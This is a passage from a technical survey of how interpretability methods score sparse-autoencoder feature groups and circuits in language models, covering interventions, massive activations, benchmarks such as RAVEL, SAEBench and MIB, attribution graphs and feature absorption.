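Suppose two features together encode the day of the week, and their activations always lie on a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Setting only the first feature to its mean of 2 moves the pair off the circle by 0.36 on average, and on some days not at all. Setting both to their means puts the pair at the centre, a distance of 1 from every state the model normally enters. Training never directly constrained what the later layers do there, so the readout may reflect arbitrary details of the weights as much as the missing information.

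Resampling avoids this if both values come from the same input, because the pair then moves to another point on the circle. Drawing them from separate inputs breaks the correlation. If one input gives (3, 2) and another gives (2, 3), taking one value from each gives either (3, 3), which lies outside the circle, or (2, 2), which is the centre again. *Causal scrubbing* treats joint and separate draws as tests of different hypotheses. Separate draws test the stronger claim that the correlations among the members don't matter either. The members should be resampled together unless the hypothesis includes that claim.

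Even a natural combination can conflict with the rest of the network. For example, the pair might encode Tuesday after the replacement while features outside the group still encode Friday.

Removing many contributions also changes the length of the activation vector, and later layers rescale the vector by its length. Imagine 16 features that each contribute a vector of length 2, all at right angles to one another and to the remainder, which has length 6. The whole vector has length 10. Removing one feature shortens it to 9.8, so rescaling enlarges what is left by about 2 per cent. Removing all 16 shortens it to 6, so rescaling enlarges the remainder by 67 per cent. If the remainder had contributed 1.5 to the readout, rescaling alone would raise that to 2.5. Replacing the features' values with those from a matched input usually changes the length less, because it puts back contributions of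 similar size.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Activations can leave their natural range without harm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention cause such shifts, and distinguishes harmless shifts from pernicious ones. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs don't activate, because the model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses.

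One safeguard is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2 and classes a flagged activation as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two answers. But a component that matters would also have a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish its effect from one caused by an unnatural activation.

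In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested distance measures by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' normal behavior. After each intervention that produced the expected verb or pronoun, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the answer depended on them. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying answers that did, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 across the four models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Interventions that worked through a planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine interventions were. The Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with an AUROC of 0.82 in one setting and 0.32 in another.

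Liu and Chen got better results by looking further downstream. They repeated each intervention while holding every later neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. It scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Joint replacement can easily produce an unnatural combination of ordinary values, as it does at the centre of the circle.

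It isn't clear how often this happens in models that nobody has tampered with. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen, one method relied on such neurons for about 30 per cent of its successes on verb agreement. That method trains a direction to swap but isn't allowed to use the direction that normally carries the answer. In models with planted pathways, methods that train the intervention found those pathways very often. Li and Janson's best constants also come from an optimiser, so there is reason to be cautious about them, although Liu and Chen didn't test them.

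### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

An experimenter who replaces a group must also decide what to do with the SAE's error. Ma and colleagues kept it. When the new values come from another input, though, keeping the error can preserve information from the original prompt. For example, if the error on "The parents" carries some information that the noun is plural, later layers can still use it after the experimenter makes the features singular, and the group's effect will then look too small.

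Dropping the error removes this hidden source, but if the reconstruction alone gives a readout of 2.4 instead of 3.0, the test measures how far replacing the group lowers the readout from 2.4. Delisle and Tan (2026) drop the error in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, comparing the reconstruction without a feature to the full reconstruction. They separately report how much the reconstruction itself harms the model, which is necessary because a feature could have a large effect only in the damaged model.

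With a matched input, the experimenter can also treat the error as an extra member of the group and take its value from the other prompt. Running the test with and without this extra member shows how much of the difference between the prompts lies outside the dictionary.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan's main finding concerns which features look important. Language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Largely because of these values, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

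An SAE has to reconstruct this dominant direction, but it can use several features instead of one. Each can point partly along the direction and partly elsewhere, as long as the other parts cancel. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. For example, if the vector is (6, 0), with the first number measured along the dominant direction, two tiles can contribute (3, 4) and (3, −4), whose second components cancel.

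| Features removed | Vector left | Error along the direction | Error across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | (3, 4) or (3, −4) | 3 | 4 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 6 | 0 |

Removing one tile introduces a sideways error that removing both does not. If the later layers are sensitive to that error, each tile looks important on its own. But another SAE could have used (3, 5) and (3, −5), or features pointing sideways in a completely different direction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no close counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

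The joint ablations show how misleading a simple check for additivity can be. For the 50 most important features in Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan removed either the whole of each feature's contribution, only the part along the dominant direction, or only the part across it. The table gives the increase in the model's loss, in nats per token:

| Part removed | Sum of 50 separate effects | All 50 together |
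|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Across it | 5.07 | 1.98 |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the group is almost perfectly additive. The other rows show that the two totals have different causes. Removing features one at a time does damage mainly by breaking the cancellation, while removing them all does damage mainly by deleting the dominant direction. The close match between 5.50 and 5.65 is a coincidence. (The joint run also had to use a different number format, because the values became too large for the original one.)

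Delisle and Tan also removed larger clusters, each containing every feature unusually well aligned with the dominant direction. In GPT-2, removing all 455 such features raised the loss by 2.39 nats, about half the sum of the separate effects of the 50 most important features (4.83). In Llama-3.1 8B, removing a cluster of 935 features raised the loss by 2.63 nats, more than three times the sum for the top 50 (0.83). The clusters and the top 50 are different sets, so these figures don't measure interaction within either. But they show that estimating a cluster's effect from a list of single-feature effects can give a result that is far too high or far too low.

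Choosing a group by activation doesn't avoid the problem, because at tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were noticeably aligned with the dominant direction. Changing the replacement value doesn't reliably avoid it either. Rankings from mean ablation were as unstable as those from zero ablation. Replacing only the nonzero activations, with other nonzero values of the same feature, raised the share of top features that recurred in another SAE to 83 per cent in GPT-2, but only to 27.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

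Delisle and Tan had good results with a simpler remedy, which was to leave out the features aligned with the dominant direction, roughly 1 to 4 per cent of the dictionary, and rank the rest. Between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the new top 50 then recurred. The problem was also much smaller in some models. It hardly appeared in the two Gemma-2 models, and in Llama-3.1 8B excluding the first token cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent. The same exclusion left the share at 99.7 per cent in Qwen.

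### Changing one attribute and sparing the rest

A large effect on the readout doesn't show that a group is specific to what it is supposed to represent. Delisle and Tan checked this with a matched-input test. They picked five features from each top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence with a different subject, which should switch the model between "is" and "are". They then used the values from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed, which should not change the verb. A test succeeded only if both happened. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was 0 per cent with the original ranking and 31.9 per cent after they excluded the aligned features.

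RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) scores the two requirements separately. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench, for example, the model reads prompts about Paris, and the test tries to make it answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. An optimiser selects a group of features, and the test replaces their values with the ones they have on "Tokyo". The cause score measures how often the targeted attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how well the replacement preserves the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two.

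As an example, suppose there are 10 prompts about the country and 20 about other attributes:

| Features swapped | Country becomes Japan | Cause | Other answers unchanged | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected group | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Every feature | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0 of 20 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| No features | 0 of 10 | 0.00 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

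An average of 0.5 is therefore worthless, because swapping everything or swapping nothing produces it. The separate cause and isolation scores are less stable than the average. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran RAVEL five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.001 for the average and 0.019 for the cause score. The isolation score must have moved by almost the same amount in the opposite direction, so the optimiser was reaching different trade-offs between the two. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs has to exceed 0.075 to be reliable for the cause score, compared with 0.004 for the average.

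### Tests that use a classifier

Two other SAEBench tests measure the accuracy of a linear classifier applied to the activation vector, instead of the model's answer. Targeted probe perturbation uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and ablates the group of features most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the others. If ablating the "nurse" group lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy from 95 to 65 per cent and the others' from 95 to 90, the score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

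Spurious correlation removal is the automated gender test described earlier. Its score is the improvement in the classifier's accuracy on professions divided by the largest improvement possible:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60 to 81 per cent and an unbiased classifier reaches 95, the score is 21/35 = 0.6.

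Because the classifiers are linear, each feature adds its own fixed amount to the classifier's output on a given text. These tests can show whether a group separates one concept from another, but they don't involve the model's later layers, so they can't detect interactions that arise when those layers use the features.

Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal are also poor measures of separation. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known, then compared each SAE's benchmark scores with how closely its directions matched the true ones. With groups of ten features, the rank correlation between targeted probe perturbation scores and this match was −0.03. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 with groups of ten but −0.64 with groups of 500, so at the larger size better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with groups of ten, a perfect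 SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, both scores for groups of 500 fell as training went on. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model scored lower on most of their tests, but not on targeted probe perturbation.

The falling correlation for larger groups may come from the fixed group size. A good SAE represents gender with only a few features, so the rest of a group of 500 has little to do with it, and ablating those features can only interfere with the classifier's real task. A poor SAE spreads gender over many features, so it benefits from a larger group. Chanin recommends against using either test. He couldn't check RAVEL in the same way because it requires real language, so RAVEL's low noise shows only that its results are repeatable.

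### Changing the image instead of the features

Another approach changes one attribute of the input and checks whether the right group responds. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built two sets of paired images for this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. In synCUB, an image editor gives a bird one new attribute, such as a spotted breast instead of a plain one, while keeping its pose and background. In synCOCO, the editor removes one kind of object from a scene, such as umbrellas. A classifier and then a person checked the edits.

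For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues choose up to three features that together best match human annotations of ordinary images. The group counts as active if any of its features fires. TAPAScore is the change in how often the added attribute's group is active, minus the change for the removed attribute's group. Suppose the "spotted" group is active on 10 per cent of images before the edit and 60 per cent after, while the "plain" group goes from 70 to 40 per cent. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

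Scores fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, a test that several older measures failed. Groups for attributes that the edit didn't change stayed stable. The score also exposed groups that matched the annotations for the wrong reasons. For one common type of SAE trained on the bird images, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. Some of the features were probably responding to things that tend to occur with the attribute rather than to the attribute itself.

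A paired-image test avoids unnatural activations if the edited images look natural, because the model computes every activation itself. But it can't show that the model uses the group, because the edit can change any feature, and a group can track spots perfectly even if later layers never read it. Counting a group as active when any member fires also hides some changes. If one member was already firing before the edit, the group's status stays the same when a second one starts firing.

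### Random groups and partial removal

A group's effect is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage a similar disturbance would do. Groups are usually compared with random groups of the same size, but this is a weak comparison because most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, so removing 16 at random will usually change nothing. The random features should also have activations similar to the group's, as they did in Hoang and colleagues' test of pointer-like features.

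Matching activations may still not be enough when the members' contributions cancel each other. Delisle and Tan looked at the part of each feature's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction, and compared the sum of the squared lengths of these parts with the squared length of their total. In random sets, the ratio was between 0.89 and 0.99, so there was almost no cancellation. In Qwen's cluster, it was 457. Outside the dominant direction, a random group with the same activations would therefore change the vector far more than this cluster does. Matching the length of the whole vector that each group removes would be fairer.

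The other control is to remove only part of each contribution, which keeps the model closer to its normal state. Suppose removing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of each contribution lowers the readout by 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5. The effect builds up steadily, so it probably isn't an artefact of removing the group completely. If the drops are 0, 0, 0.1 and 1.5, the model may have left its natural range at the last step, but an OR gate could produce the same pattern if one weakly active member is enough to keep the readout up. A matched input on which the whole group is naturally low can help distinguish these explanations. If the readout also drops on that input, the redundancy is probably real. If it drops only when the experimenter sets the group to zero, the replacement value is the likelier cause.

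## How is a circuit of features scored as a whole?

A circuit is a group of features and the connections, or edges, between them. Scoring a circuit means checking whether it can produce a behaviour without the rest of the model, and whether anything outside it also matters to that behaviour.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), where Wang and colleagues described the name movers and their backups. Their circuit for IOI consists of attention heads, but the definitions apply equally to features. Let *F*(*C*) be the average readout when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit *C*, and *F*(*M*) the average readout of the intact model *M*.

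- **Faithfulness**: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- **Completeness**: |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of the circuit's members.
- **Minimality**: for every member *v*, there should be some set *K* of other members for which |*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is large.

The completeness test removes the same members from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares the results. If a model has two parallel pathways and the circuit contains only one, removing that pathway leaves the circuit with nothing, but the model still works. The minimality test removes other members before the one it is testing, because a backup makes no difference until the components it backs up are gone.

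The IOI circuit had a readout 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it preserved 87 per cent of the behaviour. It also seemed complete when *K* was a random set of heads or a whole class of heads, such as all the name movers. But a greedy search for the worst *K* found sets that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's original readout. Random sets can easily miss such gaps. If an OR gate has six interchangeable members and the circuit includes five, the circuit and the model differ only when *K* contains all five, which happens for 1 random set in 32.

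Measuring faithfulness didn't reveal that the backup heads were missing, because a smaller circuit without them differed from the intact model by only 0.1. Knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads showed that this circuit was incomplete.

Many later studies use a normalised version of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

where *F*(∅) is the readout when everything is ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model's average, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. However, matching the average doesn't mean matching the model on each prompt. If the model's readouts on two prompts are 4 and 2 and the circuit's are 2 and 4, the score is a perfect 1. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by measuring the distance between the two outputs on every prompt and then averaging. The distance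 can be the difference in readout or the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. On this version, lower scores are better.

### Two tests of completeness

A circuit with 50 members has more than a quadrillion possible sets *K*, so nobody can check them all. Chen and colleagues use a simpler test from earlier work. They remove the whole circuit from the model and see whether the model can still do the task. If it can, the circuit must be missing something.

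This is the shared-knockout test with *K* equal to the whole circuit. When *K* is empty, the test reduces to faithfulness, so an unfaithful circuit always counts as incomplete. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the test for this. The post also notes that adding irrelevant members can make a circuit less complete. For example, if one feature adds 3 to the readout and another subtracts 3, a circuit that includes only the first will differ from the model by 3, and deleting that feature will remove the difference.

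Faithfulness and the removal test favour different circuits. For example, a model might have six relevant features, paired into three gates that each contribute up to 4 to the readout, for a full readout of 12. A₁ and A₂ form an AND gate, O₁ and O₂ form an OR gate, and S₁ and S₂ form an ADDER, in which each feature adds 2.

| Circuit | Readout of circuit alone | Faithfulness | Readout after removing circuit | Largest gap under shared knockouts |
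|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six features | 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| All except O₂ | 12 | 1.00 | 4 | 4 |
| All except A₂ | 8 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 |
| All except S₂ | 10 | 0.83 | 2 | 2 |

The circuit without O₂ is perfectly faithful because O₁ is enough to keep the OR gate on. But when that circuit is removed from the model, O₂ remains and the model keeps a readout of 4. The circuit without A₂ passes the removal test, because A₂ can do nothing by itself, but the circuit isn't faithful. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest faithful circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test needs every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate. Searching for the smallest circuit that meets just one criterion will therefore leave out part of the mechanism. The shared-knockout test rejects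 both incomplete circuits, provided someone tries the right *K*.

The proof assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. When this assumption fails, the removal test can be very easy to pass. For example, if the whole behaviour flows through one late feature, a circuit containing only that feature passes even though it lacks all the earlier steps, because removing that feature breaks the behaviour.

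Chen and colleagues confirmed part of this in experiments on GPT-2 small. Removing circuits found with both noising and denoising did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found with noising alone. The difference was largest for the gradient-based search method, which misses OR gates entirely when it uses only noising. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so comparing faithfulness alone would have shown little benefit from finding the missing edges.

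### Finding a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues applied these ideas to SAE features in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention and feed-forward layer and on the activation vector that passes between layers. They treated each feature at each token as a node in the circuit, along with each SAE's error. Ablating every node separately would have taken far too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

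The simplest estimate, called attribution patching, is

estimated effect = (slope of the readout with respect to the feature) × (new activation − old activation)

The new activation comes from a matched prompt, such as "The teachers" in place of "The teacher". One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the slopes for every node. The estimate assumes the slope is constant between the old and new activations. If the readout rises by 2 per unit of activation up to an activation of 2 and then stays flat, a feature with an activation of 4 has a slope of 0. The estimated effect of setting that activation to 0 is therefore 0, but the readout would fall by 4.

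Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They therefore averaged the slopes at ten points between the old and new activations, a method based on integrated gradients. In the example, the slope is 0 over half of that range and 2 over the other half, so the average is 1. Multiplying this by the change of −4 gives the correct effect, −4.

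Better estimates of single effects still don't reveal interactions. In an OR gate, if O₂ stays active, the slope for O₁ is 0 all the way from its old value to its new one, so even a perfect estimate of its effect is 0. The calculation can also run in parallel for features that don't depend on each other, moving them from their old to their new values together. Both members of an OR gate then get some credit, because the readout starts to fall halfway along the path. If the gate responds to the sum of its two inputs, each member gets 2. But members of AND and ADDER gates also get 2 each, and these scores all match the Shapley values. The estimate can therefore find the members of an OR gate, but it can't show that they are redundant.

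After estimating the effects, Marks and colleagues kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold and selected edges in a similar way. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

### How well the feature circuits scored

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested circuits on subject-verb agreement by setting every node outside the circuit to its average value, then calculating normalised faithfulness on new sentences. The circuits were applied only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the first layers tend to respond to particular words, which might not appear in the new sentences. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half.

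This comparison exaggerates the advantage of features. An error node is an entire vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. Performance collapsed when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the vectors passing between layers, but removing only those for attention and feed-forward layers did less harm. The comparison also used neurons from the layers' outputs, which give larger circuits than neurons from inside the feed-forward layers.

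To test completeness, they removed the circuit and calculated the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should be close to 0. Removing a few nodes was enough to eliminate the model's performance, even with all the SAE errors left in place. This shows that the model depends on those nodes, but it's weaker evidence that the circuit contains everything relevant, since removing a bottleneck would have the same effect.

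Circuits that people can read are much less faithful. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, few enough for someone to label. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, though it shows a sensible sequence of steps in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, carries that information past the clause and promotes the matching verb.

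### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a circuit for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version based on cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one.

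Replacing all of a model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure.

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations. The result reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt, and the direct effects between features become linear. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is the activation of *s* multiplied by a fixed weight, and the edges into *t* add up to its input. Because adding the errors back guarantees that the outputs match, ordinary faithfulness would be 1 however bad the transcoder was.

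Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the graph depends on errors. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total input to each node, so that a node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. They calculate two scores:

- The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt instead of to an error.
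- The **completeness score** is the share of each node's input that comes from features or words instead of errors, averaged over nodes with more weight on influential ones.

For example, if the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error, and that feature gets half of its input from a word and half from another error, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is the weighted average of 0.8 for the output (weight 1) and 0.5 for the feature (weight 0.8), which is 0.67.

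The replacement score falls quickly as paths get longer, because some of the input at each step can come from errors instead of features or words. If each node gets 80 per cent of its input from features or words, 64 per cent remains after two steps and 41 per cent after four. This probably explains much of the difference in this score between cross-layer transcoders and ordinary ones. On one prompt, the cross-layer version scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for a separate transcoder at each layer. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long for the cross-layer version and 3.7 for the per-layer version.

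Completeness means something different here than in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A graph could have a completeness score of 1 and still lack a backup, because by default it contains only features that are active on the prompt. Because the score uses absolute values, an edge that suppresses a feature counts the same as one that activates it. Since the attention patterns are frozen, a perfect score doesn't mean that the graph explains why the model attended to a particular word.

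### Supernodes

Even after pruning, a graph can contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one unit. They wanted the members of a supernode to activate one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They tried automatic clustering, but no single method could produce all the groupings they needed, so they grouped features by hand.

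They didn't measure how coherent the groups were or how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explained. They deliberately left features that are necessary but uninteresting out of the diagrams, such as one for "this is a maths problem".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested its diagrams by intervening on whole supernodes. It usually set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original activation, then checked whether later supernodes and the output changed as the graph predicted. For the "DAG" prompt, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the supernode for saying "DA". On "36+59=", suppressing the features for the final 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, which changed only the final digit.

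These tests are fairly weak evidence for the details of a graph. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to appear, because the experiment uses the same linear weights as the graph. Only the effects further along a path really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. A supernode's effect also depends on how many features it contains. The supernode for saying D contained six features, but the one for saying A as the second letter contained only one and had little effect until they increased the strength of the intervention fivefold.

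More systematic checks gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Disturbing the original model and the version built for the prompt in the same way produced similar changes one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

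### Automating the grouping

Labelling and grouping the features in one graph can take one to two hours, so several later projects automate it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model short descriptions of a graph's features and had it sort them into supernodes. They compared its groupings with human groupings of 15 Gemma-2-2B graphs built with features from single-layer transcoders. Another language model wrote a joint description of each supernode and took two tests: picking the supernode's member from ten feature descriptions, and picking the five texts out of ten that activated at least one member.

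| Grouping | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic (top 100 features) | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The test with feature descriptions favours the automatic method, because the method grouped the features using the same kind of description. The test with texts is fairer, and the automatic and human groupings scored about the same on it. But a person may group features by their role in the graph even if their descriptions differ, and doing so doesn't raise the score on either test.

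Patel and colleagues also tested 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 97 of them, their method found a supernode for the intermediate step, which is Texas in this example. Setting those supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. The method did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

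*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups components by what they do. It uses neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the same procedure could work for features. For each neuron, it estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible answer. Two neurons count as similar only if both sets of estimates match, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions end up in different groups.

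The groupings were scored in three ways: whether neurons resembled their own group more than others, how uneven the group sizes were, and how often two members of a group had entirely opposite effects on the answers. With 64 groups, the share of pairs with entirely opposite effects rounded to zero, compared with 10.3 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering method. The groups were also much more even in size. They weren't sharply separated, though, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

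Interventions gave more direct evidence. For the Dallas question, removing the "Dallas Texas" group reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Most other groups had little effect when removed alone, which could mean that they were irrelevant or that other groups compensated for their removal.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes made Llama give dangerous advice about pills. Removing a group of 13 neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 per cent, although incoherent answers also rose from 5 to 21 per cent. Harmful answers also became more common when they removed another group (56 per cent) or doubled it (38 per cent). Researchers therefore can't tell from a group's importance which way to steer it.

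Such effects might only show that the groups contain influential components. To control for this, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) suppresses the features labelled with one concept and amplifies those labelled with another, then compares the result with that of intervening on the graph's most influential features, whatever their labels. The two interventions are matched for total influence, so if the labelled groups do better, the benefit must come from which features they contain.

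### How much scores depend on the method

Most evidence about the reliability of circuit scores comes from heads, layers and the connections between them, not from features. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* re-examined several published circuits in 2024 and found that small, reasonable changes to the ablation method often altered their faithfulness considerably. According to a summary of the work, the IOI circuit scored consistently higher on prompts in which the repeated name came first than on those in which the other name did. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the average activations, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87 per cent. The suggested explanation is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers, whereas a larger average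 only removes information.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the order of the names in a prompt affects a circuit's score. With one gradient-based method, a GPT-2 circuit found on prompts with the repeated name first scored 0.12 on that order and −0.25 on the other. A circuit found on the other order scored −0.12 on its own prompts and 0.20 on those with the repeated name first. This second circuit did better on prompts it wasn't built for, so its score depended more on the test prompts than on the prompts used to find it.

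A circuit can also outperform the model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 attention heads running alone did better than the intact model on both kinds of label tested. This can happen if the circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. Whether such a circuit is better than one that matches the model depends on the aim.

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scores the two aims separately. It compares circuit-finding methods by measuring the faithfulness of each method's circuits at several sizes, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a constant faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. If circuits with a quarter,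 half, three quarters and all of the edges have faithfulness of 0.6, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0, the CPR is 1.0 and the CMD is 0.2. A method that matched the model at every size would have the same CPR but a CMD of 0.

Averaging over sizes doesn't help someone choose between two circuits of the same size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this choice on pairs of circuits that came from the same search method and had the same number of edges. It checked whether the more faithful circuit, as measured by KL divergence with resampled activations, also performed better on new data. On one set of tasks, the more faithful circuit performed worse in 13.2 per cent of pairs for a learned-mask method, 20.6 per cent for a greedy search, and 15.9 and 24.4 per cent for two gradient-based methods. Choosing at random would be wrong half the time, so faithfulness is informative but far from decisive. Some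 disagreement is expected, because a circuit can match the model more closely, mistakes included, without doing the task better. In pairs where the more faithful circuit performed worse, choosing it lost an average of 11.75 percentage points of performance for the learned-mask method with zero ablation.

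## How can a score detect features that split, absorb or duplicate one another?

A dictionary might have one feature labelled "mathematics" and another labelled "algebra". Both should fire on a text about quadratic equations, since all algebra is mathematics. But it might be that only the "algebra" feature fires there, while the "mathematics" feature fires on every other branch, such as geometry and statistics.

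Both features can still score 1.0 in a detection test. For the "mathematics" feature, the scorer sees ten snippets that activate the feature, all clearly mathematical, and ten random snippets that don't. If one snippet in 500 is about algebra, the random ten have only a 2 per cent chance of including one, so the explanation "mathematics" will usually score 1.0. But anyone who uses the "mathematics" feature to find mathematical text will miss all the algebra. Ablating it on an algebra problem will also change nothing, so it will look as if the model doesn't use the general concept there.

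Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault absorption. It is one of several ways in which features can share out a concept:

| Arrangement | Active on a geometry text | Active on an algebra text |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting | "mathematics" and "geometry" | "mathematics" and "algebra" |
| Splitting | "geometry" | "algebra" |
| Absorption | "mathematics" | "algebra" |
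| Duplication | One "mathematics" feature | Another "mathematics" feature |

Splitting can be harmless. In the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and together they cover all the words starting with L. Absorption is worse because the general feature appears to cover the whole concept, and nothing about that feature reveals the exceptions.

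### Why training favours absorption

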